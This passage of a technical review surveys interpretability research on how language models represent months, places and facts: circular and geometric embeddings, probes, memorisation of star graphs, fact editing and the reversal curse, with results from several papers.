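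Years don't repeat, so the theory predicts an open curve for them instead of a circle. Karkada and colleagues found such curves for the years 1700 to 2020 in both Wikipedia word vectors and Gemma. The word-vector curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry. Gemma also has similar vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935, because it reads a year digit by digit.

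The theory also explains why a linear formula can recover a date from these curves. Adding together waves of increasing frequency can produce a straight timeline. Doubling the number of waves should roughly halve the squared error of the best linear formula. For a map, which has two dimensions, halving the squared error should take four times as many waves. The error for the years 1900 to 2020 fell at about the predicted rate.

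To test geography, the team used the 48 adjoining US states. They built an artificial table in which the value for two states depended only on the distance between their centres, and computed its main patterns. Similar patterns, varying slowly across the country, appeared in Wikipedia word vectors, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. This evidence is weaker than that for months, because the team compared the patterns by eye and had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

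Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. In 371 chorales by Bach, two chords occur close together about as often after both are moved up or down the scale by the same amount. From this symmetry and a related one that swaps major and minor chords, they predicted that the 12 major and 12 minor chords would form two interleaved circles. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual chord vectors. They also tried to recover the positions of stars and other objects in the sky from just four astronomy books. The similarity was 0.55, which they say is about what a sample of this size should give even if the symmetry were perfect.

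### Erasing the counts between months

Months often appear together in phrases such as "from January to February", and Karkada and colleagues tested whether this creates the circle. They changed the Wikipedia table so that every pair of months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts, and left the rest of the table alone. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they changed only the table's entries for pairs of months, so each month kept its links to the other words in those sentences.

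They then made vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. They again left May out of the calculation, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the months' vectors also came close to the original counts, which were no longer in the table.

The information about where each month belongs came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. "January" and "February" occur near similar words, so they get similar vectors even if they never appear together. The time of year is a hidden variable behind all these counts because it affects which words people use.

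Karkada and colleagues turned this into a simple model. Each word i has a favourite date tᵢ, and its frequency at another date t depends on how far away that is:

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at the favourite date and lowest half a year away. If words occur independently of each other once the date is known, averaging over the year gives

P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

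where K depends only on the time between the two favourite dates. The symmetry is now a consequence of the seasons, and it applies to every seasonal word as well as to the months.

This also explains why erasing the months' own counts did so little damage. The seasonal pattern grows stronger with the number of seasonal words, while erasing those counts changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. A model with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the erased entries. A model with 1,000 dimensions keeps the strongest patterns and drops much of the rest, so the seasonal pattern fills those entries in.

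The team checked this by making vectors from a table of only the months and ten seasonal words, again without the counts between months. The months came out in the right order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" gave no clear order. The error kept falling as the team added seasonal words, and using four times as many roughly halved it. Random words helped much less. But the researchers chose the seasonal words by comparing their vectors with those of the months, using the known calendar order. The test therefore shows that a few seasonal words are enough to recover the order of the months, but not how easily anyone could find those words without already knowing that order.

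Chiang and colleagues had found something similar for analogies in 2020, when "king" and "queen" could still complete each other's analogies after the removal of every sentence containing both words. Both results are for word vectors. A language model trained on text without such sentences might behave differently, although it would see the same seasonal words. (A model can also form a map from separate links that it has memorised, possibly by another route.)

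### Maps that a probe can read

Researchers extracted rough maps from word counts long before they looked for maps in language models. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh extracted a map of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), earlier studies of real cities covered only a few hundred well-known ones and found fairly weak correlations.

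Gurnee and Tegmark used far more names and much larger models. They ran 39,585 places from around the world through Llama 2, a family of open language models, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activity at the last token of each name. They did the same for places in the US and New York, and for dates. These are the results for names the probes had not seen, with 1 a perfect score:

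| Dataset | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better, so a linear formula extracts most of the available information. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later fitted curves to the same data and found that the smaller model represents time and space on curved surfaces, much as the wave theory predicts.

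A high score may still exaggerate how much of a map the model has. If the model knew only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's position from its training labels and put every place at its country's centre. This would look quite accurate on a world map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained each probe without one country, then tested it on that country. For each place tested, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. With the largest model, this error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right position. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, which is close to guessing.

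Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence that the model has learned the features the probe extracts. Knowledge of larger regions, such as continents, could also help with a missing country. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) looked at what a probe might be detecting in simple word vectors. The words most similar to the names of southern places included "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue", so a probe for latitude could be responding to tropical vocabulary. That fits the hidden-variable account, in which geography affects which words appear together, but responding to such vocabulary is very different from having a map that the model can use to plan a route.

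Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that respond strongly to a name's position in space or time, and they consider this very strong evidence that the model uses the information. Their probes alone can't establish this, as they acknowledge. (The same doubt applies when a probe reads the positions of pieces from a model trained on board-game moves.)

### Whether the model uses the circle

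Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) addressed this question for months and weekdays through intervention studies in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found circles for both in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. They then asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct (of 49) | Month questions correct (of 144) |
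|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle clearly doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the activity directly. At the word "Monday", for example, they moved the model's activity to Friday's position on the circle and set the rest of the activity there to its average over all the prompts. If the model gets the day from the circle, it should then answer as though asked about Friday. In the early layers, the change shifted the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole layer's activity with activity from a question about the other day, so the circle does affect the answer. Moving the point towards or away from the centre suggested that the model gets the day from the point's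 angle.

A model that arranges days or months in a circle may not add them by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues found evidence for this by copying the relevant activity between two kinds of prompt. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer "14", or sometimes "114". Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but activity copied from them produced different numbers in the addition problems. If the model had simply moved around a twelve-month circle, it would have lost that difference.

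The model also used the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Switching them off reduced its accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons work with circles whose periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than a calendar. Most of the model's calendar errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle. For questions such as "twenty months after October", the model often calculated the sum of 30 correctly but failed to convert it into June.

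Both findings can be right. The model may use the circle at the word "August" to identify the month, and later layers may then treat that month as the number 8. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution that other models may work differently.

Researchers also disagree about what lies between the points on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday slightly towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

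They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday towards the next day on the ring. The predicted hour hardly changed. An equally large change in a separate direction, based on the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one or two hours. Llama-3.1-8B therefore represents the time of day, but in a different part of its activity from the ring. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the weekdays formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. The co-occurrence theory does not require anything in those gaps, since it covers only seven points, one for each word.

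## How separately memorised links become a map

The months can form a circle without appearing together because thousands of other words also vary with the seasons. But many facts have no such support. If a text pairs token 4117 with token 82 for no reason, nothing else in the text helps a model predict the pair, so the model has to memorise it. Researchers usually assume that networks store such facts as a lookup table.

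Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had models memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary links that together formed a star (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2026). The models could then answer questions about nodes that the training text had never linked, which should be nearly impossible if they had stored the links as a lookup table.

### The star task

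The star has a root and up to 10,000 arms. Each arm is a chain of nodes ending in a leaf, and the arms meet only at the root. Each node's name is an arbitrary number, written as a single token. Part of the training text lists single links, such as "4117 82", in both directions. In the rest, the model has to produce the path from the root to a given leaf. In the strictest version, the loss counts only the first node after the root on that path.

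The team used 75% of the arms for these path questions and kept the rest for testing. With 10,000 arms, that leaves 2,500 test arms. The model saw every link in the test arms, one at a time, but never saw a test arm's leaf and first node in the same example.

On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, a 12-layer transformer correctly named the first node for up to 100% of the unseen arms. It scored lower on some graphs, but still far above the roughly 1 in 10,000 expected from guessing. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

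A person could solve the task by starting at the leaf and walking back to the root, writing down each node on the way. The model has to name the last node of that walk before it writes anything. (It does get a few filler tokens first, which allow it more computation and speed up learning.)

With a lookup table, each step of the walk is a separate recall that depends on the result of the previous one, and the longest arms require up to ten recalls. In the strictest version, the model gets no help with the intermediate steps. A network that gets nine recalls right and the tenth wrong has no better loss than one that gets them all wrong, so gradient descent has no signal to follow. If there were just two ways to set up each step, ten steps would give 1,024 combinations, and only one would lower the loss.

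Earlier experiments of this kind had made the task easier. Khona and colleagues used paths of different lengths, so a model could learn the short ones first. Several other teams used paths of no more than two steps.

Nobody has proved that this particular task is hard for a lookup table. Most known theorems concern the worst case in a family of tasks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore ran a test in which they froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the transformer. It still failed after 50,000 passes through the data, which they consider preliminary evidence that the task is hard this way.

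### The same kind of star in the prompt

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star in 2024 as a task on which next-token training fails. In their version, every example has a new star with shuffled names, and the prompt lists all its links. Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated this test with stars of 2, 10 and 20 arms, and the models did no better than guessing which arm to follow.

The failure comes from how the models are trained. When a model learns to predict the third node of a path, the correct second node is in its context. It can find that node in the list of links and copy the one that follows, much as an induction head does. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) recounts that models learn these later steps early in training. After that, the steps contribute almost nothing to the loss, so they no longer help the model learn the whole route.

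Only the first step remains, and copying doesn't help with it. To produce that one token, the model has to find the target leaf in the list, work out which arm it belongs to and trace the links back to the centre, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains.

The model that memorised its star didn't need the later steps to avoid this trap. It succeeded even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained it on the first step alone. They also found that it didn't learn the path backwards from the leaf, as it would have if it had relied on the later steps.

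However, the task is more demanding when the model reads the star in its prompt, because it needs a method that works for any star. A model that memorises one star can use its whole training to arrange that star's nodes.

### A lookup table and a map

Let Φ(u) be the embedding of node u, and f(u)[v] the score that the model gives v as the next token after u. In its simplest form, a lookup table, or associative memory, is

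f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over all the links

The embeddings are random vectors, nearly at right angles to each other, and contain no information about the graph. W stores all the links. The score is high for linked pairs of nodes and close to zero for all other pairs, whether they are two steps apart or twenty.

A geometric memory has no table in the middle:

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

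In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves have to give pairs of linked nodes high scores, and arranging them to do this also gives unlinked pairs meaningful scores. The plain-language summary of *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* compares storing each link separately to a two-column table of neighbouring countries, and geometric memory to an atlas.

A line of seven nodes shows the difference. It is a star with two arms, a3–a2–a1–root–b1–b2–b3. As with the months, we can write the links as a table, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by this table replaces each node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The second-strongest pattern, or eigenvector, is

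| a3 | a2 | a1 | root | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |

The values of a2's neighbours add up to 1.41, which is 1.41 times a2's own value. The only neighbour of a3 has the value 1, which is 1.41 times a3's value of 0.71. The multiplier is the same for every node.

In the strongest pattern, all seven values are positive, so it doesn't separate the arms. The second one does, and it gives a3 and a1 the same value although no link joins them. (The Laplacian, a related table that the team uses in its analysis, adjusts for how many neighbours each node has. It gives 0.83, 1 and 0.55 for the first arm, with the same signs.)

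Suppose the embeddings contain only these two patterns, each scaled by the square root of its strength. The scores for a3 are then:

| | a2 | a1 | root | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two patterns | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.11 |

The first step from the root towards a3 must be either a1 or b1. The lookup table scores both at zero. With the two patterns, a1 scores 0.34 and b1 scores −0.01, so one comparison gives the answer that would otherwise take a chain of recalls. The links are also still there, since each node, apart from itself, scores highest with its actual neighbours.

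Strong patterns carry long-range information because they last over many steps. Multiplying by the table six times counts the six-step routes between nodes. These multiplications make the second pattern eight times larger and shrink the third, which has a strength of 0.77, to about a fifth of its original size.

The large stars showed the same kind of arrangement. A leaf's embedding was more similar to that of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms. On a ring of 15 nodes, the similarity between two nodes' embeddings fell gradually with their distance around the ring, although the training text listed only immediate neighbours.

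### Explanations that did not hold up

Models seem to form a map even without training on the path questions that a map helps answer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on single links only, and the arms still formed clusters, more clearly in Mamba than in the transformer. When the team then trained the transformer on the first step of some paths, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths. That accuracy usually collapsed with further training, but the model could hardly have reached it without already having a usable map.

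Networks seem to form maps even when they have room for a lookup table. Theoretical work by Nichani and colleagues implies that a network with embeddings of about 400 numbers can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations. That is enough for a star with 50,000 nodes, which has about 50,000 links, or 100,000 counting both directions. The team also froze the embeddings of small networks and trained a single layer between them, so the networks could only use a lookup table. These networks memorised every link. When the embeddings were free to change, the same networks formed maps, even without weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorising.

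In the team's experiments, gradient descent found a lookup table sooner than a map. A lookup table formed in about 2 steps on small graphs, while a map took about 100 in one experiment and about 200 in others. But the 2-step result requires a wide network and a high learning rate. With embeddings of 32 numbers instead of 512, the lookup table for a small star took roughly 500 steps. At the highest learning rate tested, a lookup table formed but a map did not. The experiments therefore show that a model can end up with a map even when a lookup table is easier to find, but they don't show that a lookup table is always easier.

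The last explanation, that a map is a shorter description of the data, doesn't hold for arbitrary links. It would be plausible for regular data, where a rule takes less space than a list of examples, but arbitrary links follow no rule. For the ring of 15 nodes, the team's formulas give about 59 bits for a lookup table that stores each link in one direction, and about 87 bits for a map. Storing both directions doubles the table's size and makes the map shorter, but small transformers also formed maps when the text gave each link in only one direction. The table and the map also need weights of similar size, differing by a factor of two at most.

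It is still unclear why a network forms a map when a lookup table would fit, is easier to find and is just as short. The team calls this the memorisation puzzle. The experiments rule out only simple versions of these explanations. The team accepts that a subtler kind of simplicity, such as how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly, might still favour maps.

### Spectral bias in a simpler network

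Noroozizadeh and colleagues have part of an answer for a much simpler network. It is based on Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. The network has a single table of embeddings, and the score for two nodes is the dot product of their embeddings. Because there is no layer in between, the network can't form an ordinary lookup table as an alternative to the map.

If V is the table of embeddings, each training step changes it by

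ΔV = η C V, where C = (T − P) + (T − P)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, T contains the true probabilities of moving from each node to its neighbours, and P contains the model's predictions. The embeddings start out large and random, so each is far more similar to itself than to any other, and the network predicts that every node follows itself. C therefore shrinks nearly every pattern in the embeddings at first. It shrinks jagged patterns, which change sign from one node to the next, much faster than smooth ones.

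For the seven-node line, with a learning rate of 0.1 and C held fixed for ten steps, about 82% of the second pattern would remain, but less than 1% of the most jagged one. In real training, C changes too. Its shrinking effect weakens as the embeddings become more alike, and reaches zero first for the smoothest patterns. Training then settles with only those patterns left. This tendency towards a few strong, smooth patterns is called spectral bias.

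Many earlier theories relied on limiting the number of dimensions to remove weak patterns, as with Karkada and colleagues' word vectors. The simpler network had 100 dimensions, far more than its number of nodes, but used only two dimensions for a ring. Some theories also require training to stop before weak patterns grow, whereas longer training removes them in this network. If training continues too long, though, a nearly uniform pattern may take over and all the nodes may end up in the same place.

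The explanation rests partly on an unproven observation that the patterns seem to stay the same throughout training while only their strengths change. It also doesn't solve the puzzle for transformers, which can form either kind of memory. Their maps are less tidy than the simpler network's, and the team conjectures that transformers have the same spectral bias but mix their maps with some lookup memory.

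Deeper networks often add zigzag patterns, in which neighbouring nodes are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. In the seven-node example, the plain map gives a2 a score of 0.58 with itself and 0.55 with a1, so it would wrongly predict that a2 follows itself. Zigzag patterns correct this fault by lowering nodes' scores with themselves. When the researchers added links from each node to itself, which made such predictions correct, the zigzags usually disappeared.

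*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) proposes instead that embeddings will reflect a graph's structure if they contain some of its distances, respect the symmetries of the task and have few dimensions. This may well explain how maps form in networks trained to compare distances, but it doesn't easily explain maps that form from single links in networks with plenty of dimensions.

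### Where maps fail

Training settings can determine whether a network forms a map or a lookup table. On the ring, a network with small starting embeddings and a learning rate of 0.01 formed a map. With starting embeddings 50 times larger and a learning rate of 0.0001, it formed a pure lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay brought the map back.

The large stars also required links in both directions. A transformer that saw only links pointing away from the root couldn't produce paths in either direction. One that saw only links pointing towards the root could sometimes walk from a leaf to the root, but it couldn't produce the path from the root. The researchers don't know whether the missing links damage the map or the model's ability to use it. (Language models have a similar difficulty, known as the reversal curse, with facts learned in one direction.)

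The team also tried a harder graph in which every arm keeps branching. Transformers did better than chance on it, but much worse when the test paths shared no early steps with the training paths.

Maps also have drawbacks. Recall from a map is approximate, and nodes that are close together can look linked when they aren't, so a model might invent associations. Changing one fact could disturb others nearby. Noroozizadeh and colleagues raise these as possible consequences but did not measure them in language models.

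Their evidence comes from fairly small networks trained on symbols, with one token per node and the same format for every link. For ordinary facts, *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the opposite of the result for stars: language models have trouble combining facts stored in their weights but not those given in the prompt. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also describes combining stored facts as difficult for standard transformers.

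### Random facts with several relations

The lookup view is still common in research on memory, and it may be enough for unconnected facts. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a lookup memory as a trainable table between fixed embeddings, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) uses a more complex version to model how transformers memorise random sequences.

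In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that even random facts can be stored geometrically. They made up 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations each, like a person's birthplace or occupation, and chose every answer at random. A one-layer transformer memorised all the facts with embeddings of 128 numbers, but needed at least 512 when the embeddings were random and frozen.

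In the trained network, a subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors, one for each answer to a question about that subject. The feed-forward part selected the answer that fitted the relation in the question. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts with new random ones and calculated new subject embeddings to match, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The network answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly, so its feed-forward part could not have been just a list of the old facts.

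The theoretical construction has about as many weights in total as a lookup table, but more of the information is in the embeddings. This agrees with the finding that a map need not be shorter than the table.

The two kinds of memory also lead to different errors. When the team made the embeddings too small, 84% of the network's errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, like giving someone's birthplace when asked for their occupation. In a network with frozen embeddings and about the same accuracy (57%), only 39% of errors were of this kind. Researchers could use the share of such errors as a sign of which kind of memory a model has.

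This arrangement doesn't by itself give a model long-distance connections. Each subject's embedding contains its own answers, but not the answers to questions several steps away, such as who the mother of someone's wife is. To store those too, the embedding would need space for every possible chain of relations. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 4,096 of three. A model doesn't need this extra space if it writes out the intermediate answers. It doesn't need it on the star either, because every node on an arm has the same first step from the root, so one shared location is enough at any distance. Success over ten steps on a star is therefore weak evidence that a model could follow ten arbitrary relations.

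Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in language models trained on ordinary text. They trained linear probes to predict the answer to a question from the model's activity at the subject's name. On facts from Wikipedia that the models already knew, the probes' first choice was right 53 to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer. The signal was strongest about three-quarters of the way through the layers. They did not intervene on these models, so it is unclear whether the models use this information when they answer.

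## Tom Cruise's mother and facts learned in one direction

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the order in which a model reads a fact caused the failure. They argued that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

Researchers asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

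The gap is wider than these two numbers suggest. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself, so it had already answered the first question for every one of them. The researchers also asked each reverse question ten times, because a parent may have other children, and accepted a single right answer. (Their chart puts GPT-4 at 28%, apparently on a stricter count.)

GPT-4's post-training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but the Llama 1 base models, which had no post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. A bigger problem is that the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training text. They could only assume that it describes Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother far more often than it describes him as her son, and they called this result tentative.

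### Invented people

For a controlled test, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of these people, the name came before the description in every training sentence, and for another 30 it came after. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, because paraphrases help a model use what it has learned.

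The team trained GPT-3 models further on these sentences and then questioned them about the first two groups. These are the results for the largest model:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a description exactly. The zeros are harder to explain, because guessing at random among the 30 names would have been right about 3% of the time.

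A model can learn something without getting any answers right, so the team also compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random name from the same set. In one run of the largest model, both were roughly 1 in 30,000. None of 12 runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference. As far as the researchers could measure, training on text about Daphne Barrington as the director had not made the model more likely to give her name when asked who directed the film.

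A larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did different training settings or a different family of models. The team also tried instructions about how to answer a question. Llama 1 models scored above 80% when the question came before the answer in the instruction, and below 7% when the answer came first.

The same GPT-3 models could reverse a fact when it was stated in their prompt. Given three solved examples as well, they scored between 97% and 100%, even at 350 million weights. But models have to learn this ability. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 strongly prefers the wrong name when it has to reverse a father-son relation stated in its prompt, while the larger Mistral 7B does far better.

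### How a model recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigated where a model retrieves a fact, using sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The model processed each sentence three times. The first run was normal, and the second added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer. The third kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one layer and one position, to its value from the first run. If the model then gave the right answer again, that vector carried the information.

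They did this for 1,000 facts in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Middle feed-forward layers therefore do much of the retrieval while the model is still processing the name. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, and chose to edit facts in layers 3 to 10.

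The model processes "Needle" before it reaches the words that specify which fact to supply, so it would help to retrieve many facts about the Space Needle at once. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that models do this. They converted the vector at the last token of a name into token scores, as the last layer does. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. When they used the average of the name's embeddings in GPT-2 instead, only about 4% were related, so the layers in between had added most of this information.

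Geva and colleagues then blocked attention from the last position, where the model makes its prediction, to other parts of the sentence. This showed that information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last position first. Information about the subject follows in later layers, and blocking it there cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads extracted the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

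Meng and colleagues also used their finding to change the facts a model recalls. They treated part of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table W, with a key k for the subject and a value v for what the model should recall, and altered the table so that Wk = v while disturbing other entries as little as possible. One edit made the model place the Space Needle in Paris. In a test of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But Berglund and colleagues point out that these edits work in only one direction, which suggests that facts are stored in the table under their subjects.

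### One linear map per relation

The model still has to select one attribute from everything it has retrieved. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often stand in for this step:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector at the end of the subject's name, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. To get W, the team measured how small changes to s affect o and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. The vector b is a fixed offset, and the constant β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the changes. If "plays the instrument" is linear, the same W and b should give "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

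The team tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For others, such as a company's chief executive, the model gave correct answers that the formula couldn't reproduce. The researchers could also invert the formula to calculate how to change Miles Davis's vector so that the model would answer "guitar".

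A linear map can extract one attribute from a subject's vector when that vector is a sum of attribute vectors, as in the network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained. If the vector for France is the sum of vectors for Paris, the euro and French, and these lie in separate directions, a linear map can keep the Paris vector and discard the others. When the researchers replaced one attribute in such a sum, the network's answer about that attribute changed and its other answers stayed largely the same.

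They also proved that the embeddings need only a number of dimensions proportional to the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions. Their trained networks followed this rule with up to 32,768 subjects. With frozen random embeddings, the required number of dimensions grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, or to its square root if the feed-forward part could grow too. In real language models, probes for facts about people scored 0.44 on the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranks first. That fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the layers add attributes as they process a name.

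A person's parents are among the facts that fit the linear account worst. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, fitted linear maps to OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The map for a country's capital matched the model's output 87.5% of the time, but the map for a person's father matched it only 7.5% of the time. They could partly predict these differences from what the model was likely to produce after "is known for", a neutral prompt that doesn't name the relation. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between this measure and the linear map's success was 0.74.

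When allowed to write freely about each subject, the model mentioned the right country for 96% of cities, but the right father for only 11% of people and the right mother for 10%. Parents seem to be a small part of what the model retrieves when it reads a celebrity's name.

High agreement doesn't always mean that a relation is linear. For a person's university, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can match that token without using any information about the person. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives the same warning about default answers.

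### How many facts fit in the weights

A model might fail to reverse facts because it has no room for the second direction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much room there is by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so the amount of information is easy to calculate:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
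|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |

This adds up to about 47 bits per person, without the name. (The biographies also give the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because it follows from the employer.) After enough training, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, or these details for some 300 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

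A model had to see each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per weight. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as they did without it. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so models can learn which sources are worth remembering.

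Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-style models memorised about 3.6 bits of random data per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that the family of transformers it studied memorised only about 0.8 bits of random labels per weight.

On any of these estimates, lack of storage capacity can't explain the results with invented celebrities. Picking the right name out of 30 takes about 5 bits, so storing all 30 reversed facts would take about 150 bits, and the network has 175 billion weights.

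### Why "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

The loss offers a better explanation. If A is Daphne Barrington and B is her description, a sentence that puts A first contributes

−ln P(A) − ln P(B | A)

to the loss. The second term rewards the model for predicting B after A. The probability of A after B, P(A | B), doesn't appear. In principle, Bayes' rule gives it:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

A program that stored all these probabilities in one consistent table could work out the reverse. But a language model calculates what follows B by processing B as input, and nothing in training forces that calculation to agree with its calculation of what follows A.

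The lookup memory from the previous section shows this in miniature. Learning that B follows A adds Φ(A)Φ(B)ᵀ to the table W, where Φ(A) and Φ(B) are embeddings of length 1. The new entry contributes these scores:

- B after A: Φ(A)ᵀ[Φ(A)Φ(B)ᵀ]Φ(B) = 1
- A after B: Φ(B)ᵀ[Φ(A)Φ(B)ᵀ]Φ(A) = (Φ(A) · Φ(B))²

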